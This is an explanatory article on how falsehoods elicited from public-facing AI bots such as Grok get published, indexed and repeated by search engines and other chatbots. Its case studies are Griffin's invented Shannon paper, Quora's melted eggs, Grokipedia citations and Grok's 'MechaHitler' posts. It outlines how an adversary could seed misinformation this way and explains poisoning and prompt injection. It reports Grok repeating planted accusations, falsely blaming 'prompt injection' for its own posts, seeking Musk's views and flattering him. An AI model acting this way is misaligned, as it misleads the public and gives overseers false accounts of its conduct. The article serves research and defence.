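# Seeding indexed misinformation by prompting public-facing AI bots

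## How a bot's public answer can reach other AI systems

A public-facing bot is an AI system whose answers appear on pages that people other than the asker can read. While most chatbot conversations stay between the user and the company, programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI developers may also collect a public-facing bot's answers. If an answer is false, the falsehood can reappear in a search result, in another AI system's answer, or in the text used to train a later model. An adversary could exploit this by getting a bot to state a chosen falsehood in public and relying on other systems to repeat it.

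A bot's false answer reaches other AI systems in four steps. *Elicitation* means getting a bot to state something false, through a direct request, a leading question or material the bot reads. *Publication* puts the answer on a page that others can see. *Indexing* adds that page to a search engine's stored record of the web. *Absorption* happens when another AI system uses the claim, either by looking it up to write an answer or by learning it in training. All four steps can also happen by accident, as when Microsoft's Bing repeated two chatbots' accounts of a paper that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, never wrote.

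### Bots that answer in public

Reply bots are the most visible kind. On X, formerly Twitter, a user can tag Grok, the assistant that xAI develops, and Grok posts its answer in the same thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs note in *Asking Grok* (2026) that this is unusual, since most assistants on social networks, such as Meta AI on Instagram, answer in private. They assembled 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply from a random sample of Grok's replies between March 7 and May 28, 2025. About 80% of the prompts were posted in an existing thread, and 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025.

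Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reached only small audiences, which limits the harm a false reply can do on X itself. A small audience offers less protection against the reply spreading later, since a program collecting pages can fetch a post that hardly anyone has read.

Some question-and-answer sites, including Quora, have published machine-written answers alongside those from members. Shared chat pages differ because the conversation is private until the user chooses to create a public link. Journalists have mostly covered these pages as a privacy problem. Fortune (2025) reported that after thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines index them. A year later, Nolan (2026) described the same thing happening to shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Shared chat pages also matter for misinformation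 because they sit at the AI company's own web address, even though a user steered what they contain.

Another route is through machine-written encyclopedias, mainly xAI's Grokipedia, which opened in October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles and now has over 6 million. Readers can suggest changes through a form, and the model that writes the articles also judges the suggestions, so the form has been another way to put a claim to a public-facing bot. However, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) found no accepted or rejected suggestion dated after late April, and about 13,000 waiting. It also compared archived copies of some 480 articles from before and after April 24 and found no changes to their body text. During a freeze like that, nobody can use the form to add new falsehoods or remove old ones.

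### One invented claim, link by link

Suppose someone invents the claim that the village of Little Quennock opened the world's first umbrella museum in 1911. Neither the village nor the museum exists.

In the museum example, elicitation occurs when a user asks a reply bot about the museum as though it existed and the bot accepts the premise. The user controls the question, while the developer controls the model, its standing instructions, and whether it looks anything up before answering. A user can also elicit a false answer without meaning to. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that vague or conflicting prompts can by themselves make a fabricated answer more likely.

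Whoever runs the site publishes the bot's answer. X and the bot's developer are under common ownership, so one business could in principle check the answer, label it, or take it down. On a shared chat page, the user triggers publication and the AI company hosts the result. On Grokipedia, xAI does everything, from drafting the text to deciding on corrections.

Publishers, search engines and users all affect whether a page is indexed. A publisher can keep a page out of search results but cannot make a search engine index it, and Google tells site owners that it guarantees neither crawling nor indexing. A Google spokesperson was therefore only partly right when, asked by reporters about the Claude conversations, they said that publishers "have full control over whether they are indexed by search engines" (MediaPost, *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*). Anthropic told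 Axios, for *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats, and that a chat becomes searchable only after someone posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as on a forum.

The company that runs the other AI system controls the last step, absorption, but usually had no say over the earlier ones. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, call one version of this a "citation–governance gap", in which an AI-search service keeps citing a site while a different company decides who may post there, often with few checks on new accounts. Little Quennock's museum can still appear in an answer even if each company follows its own rules.

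### What a search engine does with the page

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages for a search index or a dataset. No central registry of web pages exists, so Google's crawler finds most new pages by following links from pages it already knows. It finds others through sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners submit. It skips pages that the owner has closed to crawlers and, like other ordinary crawlers, cannot reach pages behind a login, such as social network replies that only logged-in members can open.

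Google does not index every page it fetches. It first analyzes the text, title and images, then groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. Fifty identical copies of the museum story would therefore tend to yield one candidate for the index. Google may also leave a page out because its quality is low or because its owner has added a tag that forbids indexing. When someone types a query, Google searches the index rather than the live web and ranks the matches by hundreds of factors.

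A search engine may answer a query directly as well as list links. A featured snippet is a passage copied from one page and displayed above the ordinary results. AI search writes a new answer instead. DuckDuckGo says its version scans the web for relevant content, generates a brief answer, and links to one or two sources.

AI search uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. Liu and colleagues describe the usual steps. The system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a search backend fetches candidate pages, a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages that remain. A claim can drop out at each step. A service may read a page without citing it, or cite a page without using any of its distinctive claims, so a citation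 alone doesn't prove that a page's claims reached the answer.

The museum has one advantage, which is that nobody else has written about it. A query about Little Quennock matches a single page, and no accurate page competes with it. Researchers call such gaps data voids, and Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, describe a growing worry that AI search fills them with machine-written text. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a detection tool, which classified about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. The figure depends on the detector, and a machine-written page may be accurate, but the result shows that AI search already draws on AI text even when no adversary is promoting it. Grokipedia is one source of that text. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis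 that counted roughly 356,000 citations of it across AI systems, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Absorption by retrieval and by training

Retrieval is quick. Liu and colleagues published posts about invented topics and queried ten AI-search services every day. Among the services that cited the posts, the first citation took from 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate case, they paid a marketing vendor to publish the posts, and one service cited a post within an hour.

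Retrieval is also largely reversible, because the claim is on the page and the model's weights don't change. Once the page is gone, the system should eventually have nothing to fetch. When the researchers deleted all their posts after the eleventh day of one test, citations fell, but several services still cited the missing pages over the next four days, probably from cached copies or an outdated index. Copies elsewhere can last much longer. According to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, a researcher found more than 130,000 shared chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, where deleting the original page doesn't remove the archived copy.

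Training is a much slower route, because a developer has to collect the page, keep it through filtering, train a model on it, and release that model. The model also has to learn the claim, and one page about an umbrella museum is a tiny share of its training text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text.

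If a model does learn the claim, taking down the original page protects only models trained later, and no one can simply delete the claim from the existing model. NIST divides the known methods of "machine unlearning" into exact ones, which retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier saved state, and approximate ones, which adjust the weights to reduce the influence of the unwanted text. Approximate methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees, and attackers have extracted knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

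Training can happen quickly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations in real time, and users corrupted it so fast that Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. Today's large models learn mostly from text collected in advance, and the web is its largest source. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) concludes that earlier language models therefore increasingly shape later ones. It also finds that about four-fifths of the increase in pages with AI-written or AI-edited text comes from poorly connected sites at the edge of the web, while the most central sites are the least likely to carry such text. A developer who favors well-connected sites would presumably collect less AI-written or AI-edited text.

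A single platform can feed both routes. X tells users that Grok may search public X posts and the web when it answers, and that X may share public posts, people's exchanges with Grok and the results with xAI for training. Users can opt out of this sharing for their own data, but not for a stranger's conversation about them.

### Poisoning, injection and plain asking

Two computer security terms are common in this area, and people often use them too broadly, for any case of a bot being wrong.

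Data poisoning means placing text in a training set or a retrieval corpus to change what a model says. NIST limits the term to training data and classifies poisoning a RAG system's document store as indirect prompt injection. The broader sense suits public bots better because someone who plants a post rarely knows whether a search system or a training crawl will pick it up.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document they control, and a model that reads it follows those instructions as if its user had given them. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which is which. The victim is often the person using the model.

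Asking a bot to say something false is neither injection nor poisoning. The asker is the bot's own user, hides nothing, and changes no dataset. The request can become poisoning if the asker intends the published answer to end up in another system's sources. A joke that a crawler happens to collect has the same effect on the later system, but without that intent. The umbrella museum example involves no injection at any stage, because the page about it contains a false statement but no command. The system that repeats the statement is working normally with bad evidence. Liu and colleagues make this distinction about their own posts, which they wrote to pass as ordinary evidence. More people can post this way because it requires less access than writing directly into a retrieval corpus and does not depend on hidden instructions surviving the retrieval process. A filter looking for hidden commands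 would also find nothing in such posts.

### How to judge a case

Stories about bots spreading falsehoods vary widely in what they establish, so it helps to ask the same questions of each, starting with which links anyone observed. A screenshot of a false reply on X is evidence of elicitation and publication, but not of indexing. Absorption is the hardest to show, because two AI systems that make the same mistake may have taken it from a common source or made it independently. The best evidence is an AI system repeating a detail that existed nowhere else beforehand. For this reason, Liu and colleagues put invented phrases and numbers in their posts, and checked before publishing that they didn't appear in AI answers or web search results.

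Shao treats misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, reserves disinformation for intentional falsehoods, and separates out errors that AI systems produce with no aim of deceiving anyone. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though neither Google nor the satirist had meant to mislead. A falsehood may also be intentional at one step and repeated without intent to deceive at the next, and the wording of a request may not show what the person making it intends. *Fact-check?* found that some people who ask Grok to check a post are only mocking whoever wrote it.

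The kind of evidence also matters. An incident happens in ordinary use, and outsiders usually have to reconstruct its causes. In a demonstration, someone deliberately makes something happen, perhaps only once, to show that it can. A controlled experiment varies one condition while holding others steady, or at least compares results with a baseline, so researchers can begin to estimate how often something happens and explain why.

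The July 2026 incident involving Claude conversations showed publication and indexing, but there was no sign that anyone had coaxed a falsehood out of the bot. Users shared the chats on purpose, though most probably did not expect to find them in Google. The vendor's posts that an AI-search service cited within the hour were a deliberate demonstration that reached absorption. However, a paid human service published them, so the demonstration did not test elicitation.

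## Bot-written errors that search engines and chatbots repeated

In July 2023 Daniel Griffin, a researcher in information science, tested chatbots by asking them to summarize a paper that didn't exist. He made up the title "A Short History of Searching" and attributed it to Claude Shannon, with the date 1948 (the year of Shannon's real paper on the mathematics of communication). The chatbots described the paper as if it were real. Griffin posted two of the answers on his blog as examples of misinformation, with a disclaimer that they were untrue.

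On September 29 he wrote on X that his links to the chats seemed to "have poisoned" Bing, which now presented the paper as real. According to Sims in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, Google's chatbot Bard did the same, and neither service indicated that its information came from other chatbots.

Bing could have invented its account of the paper on its own, as the chatbots in Griffin's test had. Sims reports that the chatbots referred to the material Griffin had posted and ranked it at the top of their results, which is better evidence that they had absorbed it. The material was published, indexed and absorbed in less than three months.

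### Why Griffin's disclaimer did not help

Griffin hoped the disclaimer would deter crawlers, but they collect it with the rest of the text because it is ordinary prose, not a tag that forbids indexing.

Once the page is in the index, the warning may help it rank. A sentence denying that Shannon wrote "A Short History of Searching" contains his name and the title, so it matches a question about the paper roughly as well as a sentence saying he wrote it. The language model then has to recognize that the page quotes the summary as an example of an error. If the search system passes along only the passage with the summary, the model doesn't receive the warning. The model might repeat the error even with the warning, since Sims writes that the chatbots based their false account on the warning itself.

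Griffin's remark about his links suggests another way the error could have reached Bing. *Fact check schemas for my Claude Shannon hallucination test page* (Griffin, 2023) lists shared conversations on Pi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Poe. Each conversation was on the service's own site, so if Bing followed the links, it could have read them without the disclaimer on Griffin's blog. Sims's account points to the blog post instead, but Bing may have used both.

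Griffin had also added a warning for software to the blog post. According to his record, from July 5 the post included fact-check data in ClaimReview, a standard format that lets programs read a claim and its rating. The data rated the claim about Shannon's paper "False". On October 1, after the trouble with Bing, he added the four conversations as places where the claim appeared. ClaimReview labels a claim but doesn't instruct search engines to exclude the page, and a system that writes answers from the visible text may never read the label. Google's Bard still repeated the claim, although the data listed Google's Fact Check Tools as its publisher.

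Microsoft corrected Bing and suggested that such errors are more likely on subjects people have written little about. An invented paper title creates this kind of gap, or data void. Sims calls the episode a theoretical blueprint for people who want to spread misinformation through search results, though Griffin was trying to warn people about chatbots. His case shows that a published falsehood can reach search results without anyone promoting it, but not whether an adversary could reliably do the same with a falsehood of their choice.

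### Melted eggs and the letter K

Quora's 2023 error about eggs is a closer example of a public-facing bot's error than Griffin's case, because Quora published AI-generated answers itself, while Griffin copied his chatbot answers onto a blog by hand.

The game designer Tyler Glaiel found the error when he asked Google whether you can melt eggs. Google showed a featured snippet that began "Yes, an egg can be melted". We Got This Covered's *Can you melt eggs?* traces the snippet to an AI answer that Quora had put at the top of its page. Just below that answer, a person had correctly explained that heating an egg isn't like melting ice or metal, but Google quoted the AI. Glaiel guessed that Quora often ranks first for obscure questions. If so, the AI answer benefited from a reputation that human members had built.

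The technology site Ars Technica ran the same search and got the same result. After it published a story about the mistake, Google began taking its snippet from that story, which had the correct answer. Google's experimental AI search, the Search Generative Experience (SGE), had also produced the claim that users could melt an egg in a microwave or on a stove, which Google later corrected. It is less clear whether SGE's claim came from Quora, because the wording was different.

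The other well-known snippet of 2023 lasted much longer. Matt Mazur ran Emergent Mind, a website that had collected examples of ChatGPT's output, including its mistakes. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that no African country begins with K and that Kenya only "starts with a 'K' sound". Mazur had posted it to warn people not to trust ChatGPT blindly. By August, Google was quoting it as fact, and a screenshot of the snippet had drawn more than 133,000 likes on Twitter.

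Mazur decided to leave the page up. In *Emergent Mind finally went viral* (2023), he explained that he thought it was Google's job to keep false information out of its snippets, and he hoped such an obvious error would push the company to fix the wider problem. He noted that the snippet appeared only some of the time when he searched, so the viral screenshots proved that Google had shown it but not how often.

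The same text reached Google's AI search, SGE. In *Google’s Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023), Futurism reporters asked SGE about African countries beginning with K. It answered that there were none and that "the closest is Kenya, which starts with a 'K' sound", citing Emergent Mind. This went further than the snippet because SGE had rewritten the claim in its own answer.

The reporters also found that SGE made similar mistakes in other answers. It included Kenya among African countries beginning with B, and it listed Greenland and the United States among North American countries beginning with M, even though it linked to reputable sites such as the US Geological Survey's for the North American list. An alphabet mistake alone is therefore weak evidence that SGE drew on a bad page, but the odd phrase about a "K" sound, together with the reference, is much stronger evidence.

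### Why the snippet about Kenya stayed up

In late October 2023 the journalist Christopher Ingraham shared the snippet again, and Mazur, in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic*, counted about 3 million views within days. The snippet was still there in mid-November. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president for search, explained in The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) that Google had left it up on purpose. Staff remove a snippet by hand if it breaks a policy, for example by containing hate speech. If it is untrue but does no harm, they work on the algorithm instead. Nayak argued that nobody could check all the answers in advance, because 15% of each day's searches are new to Google.

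In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found Google snippets from a second Emergent Mind page that praised the health benefits of eating glass, which is potentially dangerous. Mazur told the charity that an early version of ChatGPT had written the text when someone asked it to lie about the subject. Full Fact could not confirm this, and ChatGPT refused when the charity's staff tried the same prompts (*Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits*, 2023). The snippets disappeared within about two days of the charity's first search, after it had contacted both Google and Mazur. Mazur had deleted the page and asked Google to drop it from the index, but Google's policy also covers medically inaccurate snippets, so it isn't possible to tell whether Mazur's actions or the policy led to their removal.

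Deleting the page about Kenya would probably not have worked as well, because the claim had also appeared on a site Mazur did not control. By November Google was no longer quoting Emergent Mind. The Atlantic traced the snippet to a post on Hacker News, a technology message board, where a user had quoted Mazur's page while discussing it, without vouching for the claim. In Griffin's case, too, the text that exposed the error repeated it.

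Google's AI search gave the wrong answer again in 2024, after the company had renamed the feature AI Overviews and opened it to ordinary users. AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* reports that the answer appeared to draw on a web discussion of ChatGPT getting the question wrong. AI Overviews also advised people to eat rocks, an idea from the satirical site The Onion, and to put glue on pizza, an idea from an old Reddit joke. People wrote both of those, so false claims written by humans can spread this way too. A bot can produce such text quickly and, on a site like Quora, may put it on pages that search engines already crawl.

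Microsoft's explanation for the Shannon error fits the Kenya case less well. Many web pages list Kenya as an African country, but few are likely to contain this particular question and a direct answer, as the ChatGPT text did. A data void can perhaps be as narrow as one phrasing of a question, even when the facts are easy to find. Ars Technica's story about eggs also suggests this, since one accurate page that addressed the question directly was enough to change the snippet.

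None of these people seems to have wanted to mislead the public. Mazur and Griffin published errors to expose them, and Quora was running a product. The glass text comes closest to a deliberate falsehood because the user had asked for a lie, but Mazur described it as a creative writing example. An adversary could have produced the same pages, but would have chosen the claim and hoped that search engines or chatbots would repeat it. These cases cannot show how often that would succeed, since they are known only because somebody noticed them, and nobody counted the wrong answers on Quora or Emergent Mind that Google did not repeat.

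### Grokipedia in chatbots' answers

The errors of 2023 came from a handful of pages. Grokipedia gives AI search far more such pages, in a format people associate with reliability. Musk promised it would beat Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Tuquero (2025) examined it for the fact-checking site PolitiFact two weeks after its launch and, in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, called it a Wikipedia spin-off with less care taken over sourcing and accuracy.

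Ahrefs, a company that sells data on search traffic, produced the first large count of chatbots' use of Grokipedia in early 2026. It gave the figures to The Verge, and Webtree Online restates them. Among ChatGPT's responses to 13.6 million prompts, about 263,000 (roughly 2%) cited Grokipedia, and about 2.9 million (21%) cited Wikipedia. The Grokipedia citations were spread over some 95,000 of its pages. Grokipedia was three months old, and beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, an extract from The Verge's report, still describes it as a minor source overall.

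Other assistants used it much less. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations* gives the rest of Ahrefs's data:

| Service | Answers citing Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 263,000 |
| Gemini | about 8,600 |
| Microsoft Copilot | about 7,700 |
| Google AI Overviews | 567 |
| Perplexity | 2 |

These raw counts depend on how many prompts Ahrefs ran on each service, so they can't be used to compare rates between services. The choice of prompts also matters. Profound, another marketing firm, found that Grokipedia made up only 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, about a hundredth of the share in Ahrefs's data. Part of the gap arises because Profound counted citations, while Ahrefs counted responses, which can each contain several citations. That alone would hardly produce a hundredfold difference, so the two firms were probably looking at quite different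 questions. Both found that Grokipedia was being cited more over time.

The citation figures that DiResta and Robertson used come from Ahrefs's next count, in March 2026. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) compares them with each site's search traffic. Wikipedia had 70 times as many AI citations as Grokipedia but an estimated 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines. Relative to search traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. A falsehood on Grokipedia could therefore reach many people through AI answers even if they have never visited the site.

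Law also offers a reason why services differ. Google's AI Overviews rely heavily on ordinary search rankings, and Grokipedia ranked badly, at an average position of about 41 for the search terms where it appeared, compared with 12 for Wikipedia. ChatGPT seemed relatively unlikely to cite Wikipedia but showed no similar tendency with Grokipedia. A page that ranks low in a search engine may therefore still be cited often by an AI system that ranks its sources differently. Google's AI Mode complicates this explanation, since it was one of the two services that used Grokipedia most, despite coming from the same company as AI Overviews.

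Grokipedia's position in search has since weakened, so a count of its citations from one month is a poor guide to the next. Law found that its search traffic had fallen to half its earlier peak by early March. Stan Ventures, a search marketing agency, reports that estimated monthly visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February to under 210,000 in April. The agency says that ChatGPT and AI Overviews also cite the site less, but search visits don't measure citations.

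### From a citation to a false claim

Most of these citations probably did no harm. Law compared 10,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on the same subjects, using a similarity score that approaches 1 when meanings are nearly identical. The median score was 0.83, while mismatched pairs averaged about 0.62. An assistant that cites Grokipedia will therefore often give much the same information as Wikipedia. But the score measures overall similarity, so one false sentence in a long article would barely change it.

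The Guardian's reporters put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, and it cited Grokipedia nine times, according to *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, Ammon News' reprint of the newspaper's story. The topics included the pay of Iran's Basij militia and the ownership of an Iranian foundation. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* adds that ChatGPT relied on the encyclopedia for claims about the Iranian government's ties to MTN-Irancell, a telecommunications company. These specialized subjects have fewer competing pages than most, and a small set of questions chosen by journalists can't establish how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia for ordinary users.

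A test by the Guardian comes close to tracing a false entry from Grokipedia into another company's chatbot. The newspaper asked ChatGPT about Sir Richard Evans, the historian who testified as an expert witness when the Holocaust denier David Irving sued for libel. According to a summary of the test by the online retailer Galaxus, ChatGPT took biographical details from Grokipedia, and some of them were demonstrably false. Galaxus also reports that ChatGPT sometimes used Grokipedia instead of established encyclopedias that contradicted it or were more precise, and that Anthropic's Claude cited Grokipedia on topics such as petroleum production. If so, chatbots can repeat errors even when an accurate page is available, as Google's snippet did despite the human reply on Quora.

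The errors about Evans may have come from Grok itself or from a source it used. A reader could also in principle have introduced them, because Grok decided whether to accept readers' suggested changes until the apparent freeze in April 2026. To show that someone had planted a falsehood this way, an investigator would need to find the suggested change, establish that Grok accepted it, and find a chatbot repeating a detail that had appeared nowhere else. The Evans answers are evidence only of the repetition.

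## Grok's provoked posts on X and their return through web search

Provoking a false reply from Grok on X is easier than changing a Grokipedia article because a user only has to tag the bot. People have done so to test it, to embarrass its owner and to win arguments. At least once, a claim from these replies returned to Grok through web search, when a newer version of the model looked up its own surname and found a meme about an earlier version.

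### What Grok reads before it replies

Grok usually replies to a tag within seconds. Its replies are short, often under 450 characters (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that the bot answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025. *Fact-check?* notes that X has since begun limiting replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

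Grok bases its reply on the question, earlier posts in the thread, and a system prompt (standing instructions from its developer), and it can also search X and the web. An incident in August 2026 showed that text from a user's profile can reach Grok too. Ordinary users can write all of this material except the system prompt, so someone who wants a false reply doesn't have to put the falsehood in the question.

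Grok's replies may also draw on hidden text written by another model. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Landymore, writing in Futurism, described one observer's theory that a separate model first writes a "Post Analysis" for Grok, and that this text had introduced the topic. The observer relied partly on replies in which Grok mentioned such an analysis, which is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent a description of its own workings. xAI instead blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. Under either explanation, the cause lay inside the company and no user had elicited the claim.

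### Why people use Grok as a fact-checker

"@grok is this true?" was the message users sent Grok most often in its first six months on X, according to Indicator, an online publication. Its figures come from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X. Mei and colleagues put the share for Grok at 21.7%, but they used broader categories and let one exchange count in several. They describe users treating the bot as a "truth arbiter" in disputes. In 18.9% of exchanges, users wanted help with an argument they were already making, and people tend to ask leading questions in that situation.

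Grok also often gives the only public verdict on a post. The main alternative on X is Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% carried a visible note, or about one post for every thirty Grok answers. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half the posts true. A wrong answer can therefore discredit an accurate post as well as support a false one.

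Grok's verdicts are not obviously worse than a professional's. On 188 posts that Renault, Mosleh and Rand gave to three hired fact-checkers, an earlier model, Grok 3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Readers often can't check Grok's answers, which is the bigger weakness. In *Fact-check?*, only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, and about a tenth offered no evidence.

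In February 2026, Full Fact's reporters began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims they were about to debunk, then asking again once the article was out. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 26 of which involved Grok. Grok identified a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as Tel Aviv, accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real, and mistook a Gujarati community event in Blackburn for a council meeting.

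Grok corrected several of these answers after Full Fact published, in some cases by referring to the charity's articles. Other corrections introduced new errors. In one, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then stated that he was not the mayor. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its list can't provide an error rate. The charity also used Grok 4 through a developer interface, and the reply bot on X may behave differently. Still, the questions were neutral and came from people who wanted the right answer, so Grok makes such mistakes even when no one is trying to elicit a falsehood.

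### The "MechaHitler" posts

Over the July 4 weekend of 2025, xAI updated the instructions for Grok's replies, directing it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims. On July 8, a troll account with a Jewish surname insulted children who had died in floods in Texas. Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about such surnames, and when a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another widely viewed thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an account, and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths.

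xAI began deleting the posts that day and stopped Grok's text replies. Three explanations of what had gone wrong then appeared within days.

Musk blamed users for Grok's anti-Semitic posts, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please (The Decoder, *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*). A few days later, xAI said that an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt and made Grok mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes more of this explanation from the @grok account, which said the instruction led Grok to "prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread" when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

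The third explanation came from the chatbot. Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* reports that the web version of Grok first denied having posted "Heil Hitler", then attributed the post to a troll who had exploited a "prompt injection vulnerability". Nothing in the published accounts supports this second claim. Users had asked provocative questions publicly, and xAI said the instruction at fault was its own.

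Musk's and xAI's explanations are largely compatible, since users can easily lead a bot that has been told to match the tone of a thread. They differ over responsibility, and xAI's account fits the evidence better. Grok's users had presumably been just as provocative before the holiday weekend, but the prompt had changed. The Decoder notes that observers also saw antisemitic replies with no clear provocation, which Musk's explanation doesn't cover. The prompt also contained the "politically incorrect" line, and xAI later restored a version of it that asked for empirical evidence. Outsiders can read the published prompts but know little about the model's training, so they can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

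Musk blamed users again in November 2025, when Grok began to praise him extravagantly. In one reply, reported in The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment*, it picked him ahead of two professional quarterbacks for a football team. Musk attributed the praise to "adversarial prompting". Such explanations may sometimes be correct, but a company has an obvious interest in blaming users, and outsiders can't check the claim without the full thread and the bot's instructions at the time.

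### How the meme reached Grok 4

Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts. Users soon found that Grok 4 gave a strange answer when asked, "What is your surname?" It has no surname, so it searched the internet for one. xAI explained on July 15 that "its searches picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'", as Willison records.

Users' provocations and xAI's instructions together elicited the name, and X published it. Pages about the episode then became searchable, and Grok 4 picked up the name through retrieval. These four links took a week at most. The evidence is unusually good because xAI itself described the search and the association between Grok and this name dates from the July posts.

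Deleting the original posts had not taken Grok's words out of circulation, because people had repeated and mocked them. This spread the meme that xAI's statement refers to. Copies had similarly kept Matt Mazur's text about Kenya in circulation.

Nobody appears to have planned this loop. The users who provoked Grok on July 8 could hardly have been trying to influence how an unreleased model would answer the surname question, and those who later asked it didn't need to mislead anyone. An adversary also could not count on similar conditions. The name had become famous within a day, and the meme was the only material filling the data void around the question.

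xAI responded by changing the system prompt. For questions about Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, the new text warned that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. The company later added that this applied even when a user asked for a search.

A second change addressed Grok 4's related habit of consulting Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when someone asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and tried to align itself with the company. The revised prompt told it to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Both instructions are narrow defenses, because if the meme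 had been about a private person instead of Grok, neither would have stopped the model from searching for that person and repeating what it found.

### False accusations from users' own profiles

In August 2026, users got Grok to post a false claim that Musk had committed a serious crime, along with a call for violence against him. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), relaying a Futurism report, writes that the users had put the statements in their own X profiles and induced Grok to repeat them.

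Users clearly elicited this falsehood on purpose, unlike most of the errors that Full Fact or Mazur collected. They wrote the accusation themselves, so it didn't come from the model's training or from Grok misreading an ambiguous picture. Grok supplied only its name and reputation, as it had when scammers used its replies to pass on hidden links. Those are still useful to an adversary, because an insult in a stranger's profile attracts little notice, but the same words became international news when they came from an AI that Musk had promoted as "maximum truth-seeking".

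The explanation that circulated afterward, that Grok had suffered a "prompt-injection glitch", came from Grok itself when users asked it to account for its posts. IBTimes UK used the phrase in its headline, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The term fits only loosely because, according to the published accounts, the people questioning the bot had also written the profile text, and they planted a statement for it to repeat, not a hidden instruction. A check on whether Grok was about to accuse a real person of a crime would have been more likely to stop the accusation than a filter for hidden commands.

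News coverage then made the accusation more lasting than a reply on X. IBTimes UK had repeated it word for word in an earlier headline, although the article's first sentence called it baseless. That correction may help no more than Daniel Griffin's disclaimer did. None of the accounts describes another AI system repeating the accusation against Musk. Because Musk is so prominent and the claim was so extreme, other chatbots would also have found plenty of text explaining that it was a prank.

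### The apology that a user requested

A statement that a user requested from Grok had already spread further in the news in January 2026. On December 28, 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request. A few days later, another user told the bot to write "a heartfelt apology note" about the image, and it did. The note expressed regret for a "failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the incident to prevent future cases.

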